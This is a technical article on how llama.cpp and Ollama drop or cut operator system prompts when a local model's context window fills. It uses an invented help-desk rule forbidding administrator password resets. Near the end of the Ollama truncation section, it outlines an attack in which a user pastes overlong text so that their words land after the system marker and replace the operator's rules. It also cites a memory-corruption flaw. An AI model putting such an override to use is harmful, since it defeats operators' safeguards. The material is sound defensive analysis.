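# What happens to operator instructions when a local language model runs out of context

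## How a local model receives its instructions, and why it runs out of room

A local language model runs on hardware that its users control, such as a laptop, a desktop with a gaming graphics card or an office server, rather than in a provider's data centre. A program called the runtime loads the model's weights and generates text from them. Llama.cpp and Ollama are two widely used runtimes. The operator, who sets up the model for other people to use, usually writes standing instructions covering what the assistant is for, how it should answer and what it must never do. These instructions go into the system prompt, a message that normally comes first in the conversation.

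A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The window is measured in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. It must hold the system prompt, the conversation so far and the answer the model is about to write. On home and office machines, the window is often only a few thousand tokens. When a conversation outgrows it, software must drop text, shorten it or refuse to continue. The text it drops or shortens can include the operator's instructions.

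### One request, from client to model

The user reaches the model through a client, such as a chat window, a web page or a script. The client, not the runtime, stores the conversation. According to *Generate a chat message*, the reference page for Ollama's chat interface, every request must include the name of a model and a list of messages, which the page defines as the chat history. Each message has content and a role, which is system, user, assistant or tool (for the output of programs that the model can call). The request has no field for a conversation ID that the runtime could look up.

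So when a user types a tenth message, the client sends the system prompt, the nine earlier messages, the nine replies and the new message. Ding, Zhu and Liu (2025), in *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents*, logged the traffic of a coding assistant called Cline and give the length of the Nth request as a sum:

length of request N = S + (p₁ + o₁) + … + (p₍N−1₎ + o₍N−1₎) + p_N

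Here S is the length of the system prompt, p the length of a user message or tool result, and o the length of a model output. The sum grows with every exchange, even when the user types only "thanks". The model receives the system prompt in the tenth request only because the client sent it again. Ding and colleagues point out that this design lets a client switch to a different model halfway through a conversation.

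The runtime then converts the list of messages into a single sequence that the model can process. It uses a chat template, a short script that writes the messages out in order and adds marker tokens to show where each begins and whose it is. According to Debian's *llama-server* manual page, llama.cpp's server takes the template from the model file's metadata unless the operator supplies another. *Chat templates*, a guide from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, gives an example in which a system message tells the model to talk like a pirate and a user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The template produces a system marker, the pirate instruction, an end marker, a user marker, the question, an end marker, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model then continues the sequence in pirate speech.

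Templates differ between models, even those fine-tuned from the same base, and using the wrong markers makes answers much worse. Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models*, an older version of the guide, shows the template for BlenderBot, an early chatbot. This template puts only spaces between messages, so a system message becomes unmarked text that runs into the user's message.

### What the system prompt is by then

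The model receives the system prompt as the first part of a longer sequence of tokens. Language models "do not intrinsically have special handling for roles", as Hugging Face put it in the older guide. The markers distinguish a system message from a user message, and training teaches the model to give the system message more weight. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the intended ranking as system prompt first, then user, conversation history, and tool output. Models learn to follow this ranking, some more strongly than others.

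Researchers who want a firmer distinction between operator and user text have to build it into the model. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes adding twelve new marker tokens to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a popular small model, along with an extra layer that adds to each token a learned vector for its level in a five-level hierarchy. The unmodified model lacks this layer, so the word "never" starts out as the same vector in an operator's rule and in a user's complaint, and the model can tell the two apart only by their positions and surrounding text. Even in the modified model, the labels would not help when the window overflows, because a token's label is lost when the token is dropped.

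A rule influences the answer through attention. Each attention layer computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value. To produce the next token, the model compares a third vector, the query, with all the earlier keys and uses the match scores to blend the corresponding values. The runtime stores the keys and values in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, describes the cache as written once per token and read at every later step.

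The runtime can also keep the cache from one request to the next. If a new request begins with the same tokens as the previous one, the runtime reuses the cache for those tokens and the model processes only the rest. llama.cpp's server does this by default, and the reused tokens are typically system prompts and chat history. Singh classes this reuse as lossless, meaning that it saves work without changing the model's output. The cache is therefore not a memory of the conversation, and if a client leaves the system prompt out of the next request, the runtime does not restore it from the old cache.

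### Why the window is small

The KV cache takes memory in proportion to the length of the text. For a standard model the cost of one token is:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per value

The 2 stands for one key and one value. KV heads are the separate sets of keys and values in each layer, and the head dimension is how many numbers each key or value vector contains. Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, has 32 layers, 8 KV heads and a head dimension of 128. If each number is stored in 16 bits, or two bytes, a single token takes up 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB.

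| Context window (tokens) | KV cache |
|---|---|
| 4,096 | 512 MiB |
| 8,192 | 1 GiB |
| 32,768 | 4 GiB |
| 131,072 | 16 GiB |

The model's weights have to fit in the same memory as the cache. Witt, in *What Is Context Length in LLMs and How It Impacts Your VRAM*, a guide for hobbyists, puts a 7-billion-parameter model at roughly 3.5 GB once its weights are compressed to 4 bits each, so an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 4 GB. At 32,768 tokens the cache is as big as the model. An 8 GB graphics card cannot hold both, and the overflow into ordinary system memory makes generation very slow. Witt advises owners of cards with 8 to 16 GB to limit such a model's context to between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. That looks cautious for a 16 GB card, which by the formula has room for 32,768 tokens with several gigabytes to spare.

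According to Ollama's *FAQ*, storing the cache in 8-bit form halves its memory use with very little loss of precision, and 4-bit form cuts it to a quarter, with a loss that may be more noticeable at long context. Newer designs need a smaller cache to begin with. Qwen3.6-27B uses full attention in only 16 of its 64 layers, and the other layers keep a state of fixed size. *Minima-KV* (2026) calculates that this model's cache takes 64 KiB per token, half as much as that of the 8-billion-parameter model above, although Qwen3.6-27B has more than three times as many parameters.

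Other factors make long contexts harder to run. Serving several people at once multiplies the memory needed. In Ollama, four parallel requests, each with a 4,096-token window, need memory for 16,384 tokens in total. A long context also slows the model, because it reads the whole cache for every token it writes. Philippe (2026) reports in *How to solve the context size issues with context packing* that a 3-billion-parameter coding model became much slower on his machine as the text approached 16,384 tokens.

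Limited memory is only part of the reason, since many windows are small because nobody changed a default. A runtime can set aside memory for fewer tokens than the model was trained to handle, which for newer models is often 128,000 or more. Docker's *Configuration options*, the manual for a tool that runs local models in containers, lists a default of 4,096 tokens when llama.cpp runs the model and the full trained length when another runtime, vLLM, does (with a note that the default varies by model). When run directly, llama.cpp's server starts from the length recorded in the model file, then reduces whatever the operator left unset until everything fits in the device's memory. This can shrink the window to as little as 4,096 tokens. Ollama bases the window on the graphics card's memory and, according to Ollama's *Context length*, allots 4k tokens below 24 GiB. The same model file can therefore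 have a window of 4,096 tokens on one computer and 131,072 on another, even if neither owner chose the figure.

Docker warns that its command for inspecting a model shows the maximum context window the model supports, not the window in effect. Ollama's command for listing loaded models shows the allocated window.

### A help desk with 4,096 tokens

We can compare what different programs do using an invented but ordinary case. A company runs an 8-billion-parameter model on an office machine as a help desk for its staff. Its context window is 4,096 tokens. The system prompt takes up 600 of them, about 450 words, and covers opening hours, tone, the ticket system and a tool the model can use to reset passwords. It includes the sentence "Reset a password when an employee asks, but never for an administrator account." This is a soft rule, meaning an operator's own policy that the model's training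 gives it no reason to follow. Resetting passwords is normal help-desk work, and only this sentence makes administrator accounts an exception.

The system prompt leaves 3,496 tokens for everything else, and how long they last depends on how much people and models write. Ding and colleagues list average message lengths for two large public collections of chats, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives medians from 1,058 recruited participants who chatted with 20 models. Each exchange below is a user message plus the reply, not counting the few marker tokens that the template adds to each message.

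| Chats | Figures from | User message | Reply | Complete exchanges in 4,096 tokens | Complete exchanges in 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M (averages) | Ding and colleagues | 69.5 | 214.5 | 12 | 113 |
| WildChat (averages) | Ding and colleagues | 295.6 | 441.3 | 4 | 43 |
| ThoughtTrace (medians) | Jin and colleagues | 13 | 561 | 6 | 56 |

The help desk runs out of room in the fifth, seventh or thirteenth exchange. In all three cases the user's last message still fits, so the runtime accepts the request, but it hits the limit while the model is writing the reply.

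These counts are rough because message lengths vary enormously. A single pasted error log of 2,000 tokens would use up more than half of the free space. *SOMA* (2026) finds that later turns are much shorter than the first in four sets of dialogues, including medical consultations and price negotiations, which would let more turns fit in the window. But Jin and colleagues find that user messages stay about the same length throughout and replies shorten only slightly.

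Most chats never get that far. The average conversation has 2.0 exchanges in LMSYS-Chat-1M, where over 90% of conversations stay under 1,000 tokens, and 2.5 in WildChat, where nearly 60% do. The median conversation in *ThoughtTrace* has four exchanges, though participants had only ten minutes for each task they chose. An operator who tests the help desk with a few short questions will probably see the rule hold every time, but problems arise when an employee keeps one chat open all day.

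Models that use tools heavily reach the limit much sooner. Ding and colleagues logged requests from Cline, which sends long tool manuals along with the history. Among the five models they tabulate, the lowest average prompt was 13,826 tokens, more than three times the help desk's entire window. Local coding chats run into the limit too. Philippe shows the error from one that kept its last ten messages and sent 8,860 tokens to a window of 8,192.

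### Gone, cut in part, or present and not followed

Suppose someone asks the help desk late in the day to reset the password of an administrator account, and the model does it. There are three possible causes, and the chat log looks the same for each.

A program may have removed the rule about passwords, or the whole system prompt, before the model produced its answer. The model would then have had a reset tool, a polite request and no reason to refuse. In that case, neither rewording the rule nor using a more obedient model would help.

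Truncation may remove only part of the rule. If the text breaks off after "Reset a password when an employee asks", the remaining text is a grammatical instruction that allows what the operator meant to forbid. A summary can do similar damage if it records that the assistant resets passwords but leaves out the exception. Losing only the exception can be worse than losing the whole sentence, because the model still has an explicit instruction to reset passwords.

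The model may also have failed to follow a rule that was entirely in the window. The user may have argued well, or the model may never have been very good at ranking system messages above user messages. Models can also become less likely to follow instructions as a conversation grows, which is known as instruction drift. A larger window does not help in these cases and may make things worse by allowing longer conversations.

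To tell these apart, an operator needs to see what the model received, which may differ from what the client sent. llama.cpp's server has a debugging option that saves prompts to a folder. Ollama returns the number of prompt tokens with each answer, and if that number stops rising while the conversation continues, something is probably dropping text. Neither check catches every loss, because a runtime can also delete part of the KV cache in the middle of a reply, and a rule lost that way would still appear in the saved prompt.

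## llama.cpp: deleting old tokens or stopping with an error

When the window fills up in the middle of a reply, llama.cpp's server can either delete a block of old tokens from the KV cache so the model can keep writing (context shift) or end the reply. Until August 2025, the server shifted unless the operator switched shifting off. It now ends the reply by default and refuses any request too long for the window. On the help desk, the old default could delete the password rule without anyone noticing, while the new one keeps the rule but stops the conversation.

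### One context shift, step by step

The steps below follow llama.cpp's *server-context.cpp*, the file that contains the server's main loop, as it stood in February 2026. Before each new token, the server checks whether the cache is one token short of full. In a window of 4,096 tokens, that happens at 4,095. If shifting is on, the server works out how much to delete:

n_left = n_past − n_keep

n_discard = n_left / 2

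Here n_past is the number of tokens in the cache, and n_keep is the number of tokens to protect at the start. The operator sets n_keep with `--keep`, and the server adds one if the model's text opens with a special start token, as it does for Llama models. n_discard is the number of tokens to delete, rounded down.

The server deletes the n_discard entries right after the protected ones, then subtracts n_discard from the position of every later entry to close the gap. Most current models encode a token's position by rotating its key vector, so the runtime can move an entry by rotating its key again. This takes little compute because the model doesn't have to reprocess the old text. The formula doesn't depend on who wrote a token or which message it belongs to.

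Suppose the help desk's exchanges have the median lengths that Jin and colleagues found, 13 tokens for the question and 561 for the reply. The seventh request, which includes the six earlier exchanges, is then 4,057 tokens long. It fits, but the window fills after the model writes 38 tokens of its answer. For a model with a start token, the shift then happens as follows, with positions counted from 0.

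| | `--keep 0` | `--keep 600` | `--keep -1` (whole request) |
|---|---|---|---|
| n_past | 4,095 | 4,095 | 4,095 |
| n_keep, with start token | 1 | 601 | 4,058 |
| n_left | 4,094 | 3,494 | 37 |
| n_discard | 2,047 | 1,747 | 18 |
| Positions deleted | 1 to 2,047 | 601 to 2,347 | 4,058 to 4,075 |
| 600-token system prompt | lost | kept | kept |

The manual that Debian stored in August 2026 still gives 0 as the default for `--keep`, so an operator who turns shifting on and changes nothing else gets the result in the left-hand column. llama.cpp keeps the start token but deletes the rest of the system prompt, the first two exchanges and half of the third. The remaining conversation begins in the middle of the model's third reply, with no marker showing who wrote it.

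With `--keep 600`, the rule stays in the context, and the shift deletes the first three exchanges and the beginning of the fourth. The join is still bad, because the system prompt now runs almost directly into the middle of an old reply.

In the right-hand column, the server keeps everything the client sent, so it can delete only what the model has just written. It has to delete again after 18 more tokens. The model finishes its answer with no more than the last 38 tokens of that answer, or about 28 words, in context.

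To set a positive value for `--keep`, the operator has to count the system prompt's tokens, including the marker tokens that the chat template adds. If someone later lengthens the prompt to 700 tokens but leaves `--keep` at 600, a shift deletes about the last hundred tokens of the prompt. If the cutoff falls inside the password rule, the shift may delete the exception but leave the permission. Setting the value slightly too high is much safer, because it only preserves a few tokens of the first user message.

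The server turns shifting off automatically when the operator loads the extra file that lets a model read images, and it returns an error instead of shifting if several replies share one prompt. Clients can send their own n_discard with a request. According to *CVE-2026-21869*, an entry in Debian's list of security flaws, the server accepted negative values without checking them. Once the context filled up, a negative value made the server write outside its allotted memory, which could crash it or let an attacker run code on the machine. The entry recorded no fix at the time of publication.

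### Why the reply still reads well

A model's output can stay fluent after it loses the first half of its text, so operators may not notice the loss. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) helps explain this fluency.

The study looked at models whose cache held only the most recent tokens, and found that their predictions collapsed as soon as the first tokens dropped out. With a cache of 1,024 recent tokens, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose to 5,158, while a working model of this kind would score in single digits. Putting a few initial tokens back into the cache brought perplexity back to normal. Using line breaks instead of the original tokens worked about as well, so the recovery did not depend on the tokens' meaning.

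This happens because the weights in each attention step must add up to one, so a query that matches no token strongly still has to put its weight somewhere. Models learn to put it on the first few tokens, which every later token can attend to. The study calls these tokens attention sinks.

In llama.cpp, the extra token that the server adds to n_keep can serve as an attention sink, and it probably helps a lot to keep a Llama model fluent after a shift with `--keep 0`. But this start token cannot preserve the operator's rule, because a token's cache entry depends only on that token and the ones before it. Nothing comes before the start token, so its entry is the same in every conversation. The model can therefore keep writing polite, grammatical help-desk answers after the server has deleted the operator's instructions about what the help desk must not do.

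With `--keep 0`, models whose text does not begin with a start token also lose their first tokens. If the finding applies to these models, their output should get visibly worse after a shift. This might be the better failure for an operator with a safety rule in the system prompt, because it is easier to notice.

### What the surviving cache still carries

A shifted cache also differs from the one the model would build by reading the remaining text afresh. In the help desk example, the model processed exchanges four to six while the password rule was still in the context. The shift moves the cache entries for those exchanges without recalculating them, so the rule can still influence the reply indirectly through them.

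llama.cpp's developers know this. Goodhart, compilade and Gerganov, in *memory*, a change from November 2025, discuss someone who deletes sensitive data from the middle of a cache, and note that later entries "would still be based on the state from the sensitive data". Their change concerns models such as Qwen3.6-27B, where most layers keep a fixed-size state. Those layers have no separate entry for the rule, so a shift has nothing to delete there and leaves the state as it was.

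Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Positions Are Not Facts*, measured how much of a deleted text survives in this way. They gave models chains of facts followed by updates. In one example, the text says that Mike Mignola created Abe Sapien, adds that he works for Dark Horse Comics, and later changes the creator to Andrew Stanton, who works for Pixar. The researchers made the original creator record inaccessible and asked who employed the creator according to the earlier records. In one condition, they removed the record's cache entries and moved the later ones down, as a context shift does. In another, they recomputed the later entries with the record hidden.

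| Model | Correct with nothing deleted | Correct after deleting and moving entries | Correct after recomputing entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88.2% | 74% | 32.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85.8% | 81.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 82.2% | 44.8% |

So the moved entries held much of the missing link. The task was fairly easy, however, because the name that answered the question was still in the remaining text in 520 of the 600 cases. A detail that appeared only in the hidden record was recovered less often. When a later record gave a new number and said to use the earlier unit, Qwen3-32B produced the complete answer in 36 of 60 cases with the earlier record hidden but the later entries intact, and in 3 of 60 after recomputation.

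Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *KVEraser*, want deleted text to stop having any effect. They describe the cache entries after the deleted passage as contaminated, and report that removing only the passage's own entries and reusing the rest can fail completely. One of their uses is removing malicious instructions that an agent has read from a file, so they evidently expect instructions, as well as facts, to leave traces.

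Counting on such traces to protect administrator accounts would be rash. No published experiment appears to have measured whether models obey operators less after a llama.cpp context shift. Zhou and colleagues tested whether models could answer questions about facts, but a model may retain enough to answer a question about a rule and still not enough to refuse a request. The nearest evidence on obedience comes from *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025), which measured how well models follow instructions after memory-saving methods delete part of the cache. Some instructions degraded much faster than others, partly because the methods deleted more of their entries, and the results depended heavily on the method and the model. Those methods use a score to choose entries throughout the text, while context shift deletes one continuous block, so the results do not transfer directly, but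 they give little reason to expect that a particular rule will hold.

The traces also make failures hard to reproduce. Suppose the model resets an administrator's password after a shift, and the operator replays the conversation to find out why. A replay with the system prompt puts the whole rule in the cache, while a replay without it computes the cache for the remaining text without the rule, so neither matches the cache that produced the mistake.

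The traces normally last until the end of the reply. The next request starts with the system prompt again, but the shifted cache matches it only up to the start token, so the model has to process the rest again. The exception is when operators let the server reuse matching chunks from elsewhere in the cache. A client could then leave out the system prompt and still get old entries that the model computed while the rule was still in the context.

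### From silent cutting to an error

Older versions of the server shortened requests that were too long on arrival, a more drastic step than shifting. The code in *server : remove self-extend features* protected the first n_keep tokens, took half of the remaining window as a block size, and removed as many blocks as necessary from the request. One of the tests sends 301 tokens to a window of 128. The server cuts three blocks of 64, and the model gets the last 109 tokens.

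The same switch controlled both this cutting and context shift, although they should have separate settings, according to a comment in the code. prfd (2024), in *server : avoid breaking KV cache when prompt >= n_ctx*, complained that the cut also spoiled the stored cache, and proposed letting the client choose how much to cut. Georgi Gerganov, who started llama.cpp, replied that the shifting logic had become "quite complicated" and hard to review. The proposal was closed without being adopted.

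The cutting was worse for the operator than the shift, because a shift affects only the rest of one reply, whereas the server cut every later request once a chat had outgrown the window. With `--keep` at 0, the model had no system prompt even for the first word of each answer. It also processed the shortened text from scratch, so the cache held no trace of the operator's instructions. The client still received a normal response. In llama.cpp's *test_ctx_shift.py*, the only sign of the cut is a field named "truncated", set to true, so a client that ignored this field could not tell the user about the cut.

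The developers turned context shift off by default on 19 August 2025. Gerganov, posting on the code-sharing site GitHub as ggerganov (2025), wrote that the feature had been useful with pre-trained models and raw text completion but was now causing a lot of confusion. A model continuing a long story can lose the first chapter and still write the next paragraph, but a chat depends on the markers that separate messages. When a user asked about turning the feature back on, Gerganov strongly advised against it for chats because it can destroy the structure of the chat template and so lower the quality of the answers. The change also makes operators' rules safer, though the discussion doesn't mention them.

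*server : do not return error when running out of context* (ngxson, 2025) had already made the server return an unfinished answer, rather than an error, when a reply fills the context window. In a streamed reply, the reason given for stopping is "length". Clients also get "length" when a reply reaches a limit they set, so the "truncated" field is a better way to tell the two cases apart. The tests check that it is true when the context runs out and false when the reply reaches the client's limit.

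ngxson (2025), in *server*, added a separate error type, `exceed_context_size_error`, for requests that are too long. In streaming mode, the server still sent this error with the HTTP status code for success until llama.cpp's *server : return HTTP 400 if prompt exceeds context length* changed the code to 400 (bad request). The error includes the length of the request and the size of the window, so a client can calculate how much to remove. A request of exactly 4,096 tokens is already too long for a window of 4,096, since the model needs room for at least one token of reply.

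The same change removed the bad advice in the old message to increase the context size "or enable context shift". An operator who followed the second suggestion and left `--keep` at 0 would have avoided the error by letting the server delete the system prompt.

On 9 October 2025, ggerganov (2025) removed the code that cut overlong requests, in *server : host-memory prompt caching*, as "obsolete and not useful anymore". Since then, turning on context shift no longer helps with a request that is too long. A month later, DajanaV (2025) copied a fix from the main project that limits context shift to when the model is writing. The August 2026 manual still lists context shift as off by default.

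### One conversation under five settings

What happens in the seventh and eighth exchanges of the help-desk chat depends heavily on the version and the settings. If the seventh reply runs to its full length, the eighth request has 4,631 tokens.

| Server version and settings | Rest of the seventh reply | Eighth request |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2025, shift on, `--keep 0` | Continues without the rule | Server cuts it to 2,583 tokens, without the rule |
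| Before October 2025, shift on, `--keep 600` | Continues with the rule | Server cuts it to 2,883 tokens, with the rule |
| Since October 2025, shift on, `--keep 0` | Continues without the rule | Server refuses it |
| Since October 2025, shift on, `--keep 600` | Continues with the rule | Server refuses it |
| Default since August 2025 | Stops after about 39 tokens | Server refuses it, even though the shorter reply leaves it at about 4,110 tokens |

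On a current server, context shift only lets the model finish its current reply. This puts the rule at little risk, because the model would have to decide on the password reset between the shift and the end of that reply, and it will often have decided earlier. Models that write out long chains of reasoning before they act are more exposed, because the window can fill up before they have decided. If the client drops this reasoning from the history, the server may also accept the next request, and a shift can then happen again in a later reply.

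The behaviour in the top row is the most worrying, and it was the default while shifting was on by default. Anyone who installed llama.cpp before August 2025 and never updated it may still be running it this way. An older edition of the manual also lists a fixed default window of 4,096 tokens, so these installations are likely to reach the limit sooner than current ones and to handle it worse.

### What the error costs

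Under the current default, if the client sends the system prompt and the server accepts the request, the whole system prompt stays in the context window until the reply ends. The model may still disobey an instruction, but the operator knows that llama.cpp didn't remove it. With context shift on and `--keep` at 0, the operator can be sure of that only by checking the server's log, which records a warning with the values of n_keep, n_left and n_discard for each shift.

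Stopping with an error ends the conversation. An employee sees an answer break off after about thirty words, and then an error message on the next attempt. A larger window postpones this but doesn't prevent it. Starting a new chat restores the rule in full, though the employee has to explain the problem again. That inconvenience seems worth accepting for a rule about administrator accounts. For a companion chatbot or a writing assistant whose system prompt only sets the tone, an operator might reasonably prefer shifting with a suitable `--keep`.

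In *server : add chat truncation to keep chat going*, ltoniazzi (2026) proposed that the server shorten the list of messages before applying the chat template. The commits describe grouping messages by turn, which would avoid the half-messages that a context shift leaves behind. The operator's rules would survive only if the code exempted the system message from the cut. ltoniazzi marked the proposal ready for review at the end of February 2026, then returned it to draft. It was still open in early March, and what happened to it afterward is unclear.

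If the server doesn't do something like this, the client has to. A developer whose users keep running into the error will probably write a few lines that drop old messages until the request fits. The simplest version drops the oldest message first, which is the system prompt. llama.cpp would then accept the shortened request and answer it normally, because nothing in the request shows that the operator's rule was removed.

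## Ollama: three places where instructions can be lost

Developers who build on Ollama don't have to write that code, because Ollama shortens overlong conversations itself. It doesn't always drop the system prompt first, though people often describe the process in a way that implies it does. A course page on the programming site FAUN.dev, for example, says that when the prompt outgrows the window, the server "silently drops the oldest tokens to make room", which would remove the system prompt before anything else.

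Ollama 0.5.13, from early 2025, drops whole messages, oldest first, and its developers intended it to spare system messages. It can still lose the system prompt in three places. The code that drops messages has a gap, a later step cuts tokens without regard to message boundaries, and a context shift can delete the system prompt while the model is writing. Once a chat has outgrown its window, such a shift is likely in any reply of ordinary length.

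### Dropping old messages

In Ollama 0.5.13, a chat request first goes through a function named chatPrompt. According to a comment in the code, the function should always include the latest message and the system messages.

The function works backwards from the latest message, which it keeps without checking that it fits. At each step it adds the next older message, puts any still older system messages in front, runs everything through the chat template and counts the tokens. If the total fits the context window, it keeps the message and continues. If not, it stops and builds the prompt from the messages it has already kept.

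In the help desk example, with a window of 4,096 tokens and the median message lengths from the earlier examples, the eighth request has 4,631 tokens. chatPrompt drops the first question and the first reply, and passes on 4,057 tokens, including the whole system prompt. This is tidier than a context shift because no message is cut off in the middle. But it can separate a question from its answer, because the function handles each message separately.

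The client gets no notice that anything is missing. The server writes a log entry, but only at debug level, which operators don't see unless they turn on detailed logging. The entry is also easy to misread, because the number it labels "truncated" is how many messages the code was trying to fit when it stopped. For the eighth request, the entry would show 14, although the function dropped two.

### A system prompt followed by one long message

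The gap in chatPrompt shows up when a request contains just two messages, a system prompt and a user message, that don't fit together. Suppose an employee opens a new chat and pastes in an error log of 3,600 tokens. With the 600-token system prompt, the request comes to 4,200. The function then does the following:

1. It accepts the user message without measuring it.
2. It moves back to the system message and makes a list of the system messages before that one. There are none, so the list is empty.
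3. It counts the tokens in both messages, gets 4,200 and stops.
4. It builds the final prompt from the empty list and the accepted messages, which means the user message alone.

The model receives 3,600 tokens of error log and no instructions. That fits easily in the window, so no later step in the program raises an error. If the client describes the password-reset tool in the request's separate tools field, the model still gets that description, because chatPrompt always passes the tools to the template. The model would then have the tool but not the rule about administrator accounts.

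Longer chats don't have this problem. When the function checks the first user message, it already counts the system prompt, so moving back to the system prompt adds nothing to the total and the function can't fail there. The loss happens only when a system message comes directly before the latest message. This could also affect clients that repeat an important rule in a second system message just before the user's latest one. If the system messages and the user's message together are too long, chatPrompt keeps the original system prompt and drops the reminder.

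Two-message requests are common. Every new chat with a system prompt starts with one, and people often paste a document into their first message. Scripts that process one text at a time may send only two-message requests.

It is unclear whether current versions still have this gap. FAUN.dev's *Silent Truncation*, a page from a 2026 course on Ollama, describes the program as preserving system messages "where it can". Operators can test their own installation with `_debug_render_only`, a debugging field documented in Ollama's *api* (2025) that makes the server return the finished prompt without running the model. If an operator turns this field on and sends a system prompt with a slightly overlong user message, any missing instructions should be obvious.

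### Cutting tokens near the start

chatPrompt can return a prompt that is still too long. This happens when the latest message alone exceeds the window, or when it does so together with the system prompt in a longer chat. It can also happen with images. The function counts 768 tokens for each image with most vision models, and a comment in the code admits that this is a stand-in for a proper calculation. Requests to `/api/generate`, which takes a single prompt instead of a list of messages, have no old messages to drop in the first place.

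The prompt then reaches the runner, the part of Ollama that feeds tokens to the model. Ollama's runner in version 0.5.13 makes the prompt fit exactly:

tokens removed = prompt length − window

tokens kept = the first num_keep, plus the last (window − num_keep)

The `num_keep` option works like `--keep` in llama.cpp, again with one added for a start token, but its default is 4. So the runner keeps the first four or five tokens, removes as many as it needs to right after them, and keeps the rest. If the prompt opens with the operator's instructions, the runner removes them first. The common description fits this part of Ollama best.

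Unlike chatPrompt, the runner logs a warning that operators can see by default. Users have posted two of these warnings. One concerns RAGFlow, a program for answering questions about documents. In *Ollama truncating input prompt context size*, joelam33-coder asks about a prompt of 4,339 tokens that Ollama cut to 4,096, its default, although RAGFlow was set to 8,192. The other concerns mall, a package for running language models over tables of data. In *Users not warned when input is longer than supported context*, giocomai quotes a log entry for a prompt of 8,923 tokens and a window of 2,048, and calls the problem "annoyingly invisible" to anyone who doesn't watch the logs.

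| | RAGFlow | mall |
|---|---|---|
| Window | 4,096 | 2,048 |
| Prompt | 4,339 | 8,923 |
| Tokens kept at the start | 4 | 5 |
| Tokens removed by the cut | 243 | 6,875 |
| Positions removed, counting from 0 | 4 to 246 | 5 to 6,879 |
| Tokens removed by the shift that follows | 2,046 | 1,021 |
| Prompt tokens left for the rest of the answer | 2,050 | 1,027 |

The last two rows follow from the code and don't appear in the logs. The cut leaves the window full, so the model can write only one token before the runner has to shift the context to make room. In the RAGFlow case, the warning shows a loss of 243 tokens, or about 180 words, but from the second token of the answer onward the loss is 2,289 tokens, more than half the prompt. The mall user lost 77% of the prompt to the cut and 88% in all.

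Had the help desk's system prompt stood at the front of the RAGFlow prompt, the cut would have removed 243 of its 600 tokens. A password rule near the end would have survived the cut, only to disappear in the shift. (In a two-message request, chatPrompt would have dropped the whole system prompt beforehand, and the cut would have fallen on the user's text.)

The few tokens that the runner keeps can make a user's text look like operator instructions. With Llama 3's template, the first five tokens are the start token and the markers that open a system message. If the cut removes everything from there to the middle of the user's text, the user's words directly follow the system marker. The model may then give them the weight it has learned to give an operator's instructions. There seems to be no published test of how often this happens, but an employee who knows about the cut might be able to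 attack the help desk by pasting in enough text to replace the operator's rules with new ones.

### Losing the system prompt during the answer

The system prompt can also disappear from a request that fits, because the runner shifts the context when the reply fills the window. Ollama's formula in version 0.5.13 is:

tokens deleted = (window − num_keep) / 2 − free space

The free space is zero when the window is full. With a 4,096-token window and a num_keep of 4, the runner deletes (4,096 − 4) / 2 = 2,046 tokens, starting with the fifth token of the system prompt. It logs the deletion only at debug level.

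Suppose the employee's error log has 2,000 tokens, bringing the whole prompt to 2,600, and the model starts reasoning through the log line by line before it answers.

| Tokens generated | What the model can still attend to |
|---|---|
| Up to 1,496 | The whole prompt and everything it has written |
| 1,496, when the first shift is due | The first 4 tokens, the last 550 tokens of the user's message, and its own 1,496 tokens |
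| 3,542, when the second shift is due | The first 4 tokens and its own last 2,046 tokens |

After the first shift, the password rule is no longer in the cache. If the employee typed "please reset the admin account" below the log, that request is still there, because it falls within the last 550 tokens of the message. After the second shift, the user's message is gone too, and the model continues from its own notes, which may mention the rule. If they don't, the model has to decide about the password reset with only whatever faint traces the rule left in the surviving cache entries.

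As with llama.cpp, the next request restores the system prompt, which makes the failure hard to investigate. If an operator asks the model about administrator accounts right after the mistake, it will probably state the correct rule.

### Why this happens again and again in long chats

This can happen without long reasoning. chatPrompt reserves no room in the window for the reply. In a chat that has outgrown the window, it adds old messages until the next one doesn't fit, so the space left is smaller than that message. If that message is an earlier reply, a new reply of the same length won't fit either. If it is a user message, the space is usually even smaller.

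The table shows what this means for the help desk, using the message lengths that Ding and colleagues and Jin and colleagues report.

| Chats | Prompt after chatPrompt | Room for the reply | Typical reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M (averages) | 4,078 | 18 | 215 |
| WildChat (averages) | 3,843 | 253 | 441 |
| ThoughtTrace (medians) | 4,057 | 39 | 561 |

With the ThoughtTrace lengths, the model first loses the system prompt in the seventh exchange, before chatPrompt has dropped anything. It writes about 40 tokens with the system prompt in the cache and about 520 without it. In the eighth exchange, chatPrompt drops the oldest question and reply, the prompt is again 4,057 tokens long, and the same thing happens. From the seventh exchange until the chat ends, the model writes more than 90% of each reply after the operator's rules have left the cache, even though every request contains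 them and chatPrompt always keeps them.

The password rule only has to last until the model decides about the reset. Rules about what the text may contain, such as "never give medical advice" or "do not reveal internal server names", have to hold until the last sentence and are the most at risk here.

Ollama doesn't report a shift to the client, but the client can detect one from the final response, which gives the number of prompt tokens and the number of generated tokens. If their sum is larger than the window, the runner must have shifted. A prompt count exactly equal to the window may mean that the runner cut the prompt, because its cut produces that number. Both checks rely on the prompt count including tokens reused from the cache, as it does in version 0.5.13. Since July 2025, clients have also been able to query Ollama for the context length of a loaded model.

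### What num_keep can and cannot protect

An operator can prevent some of these losses by raising `num_keep`. Setting it to 600, the length of the system prompt, makes both the cut and the shift start after the operator's instructions. In the reasoning example, the first shift would then delete 1,748 tokens of the error log and keep the rule. The operator has to count the tokens as carefully as for `--keep`.

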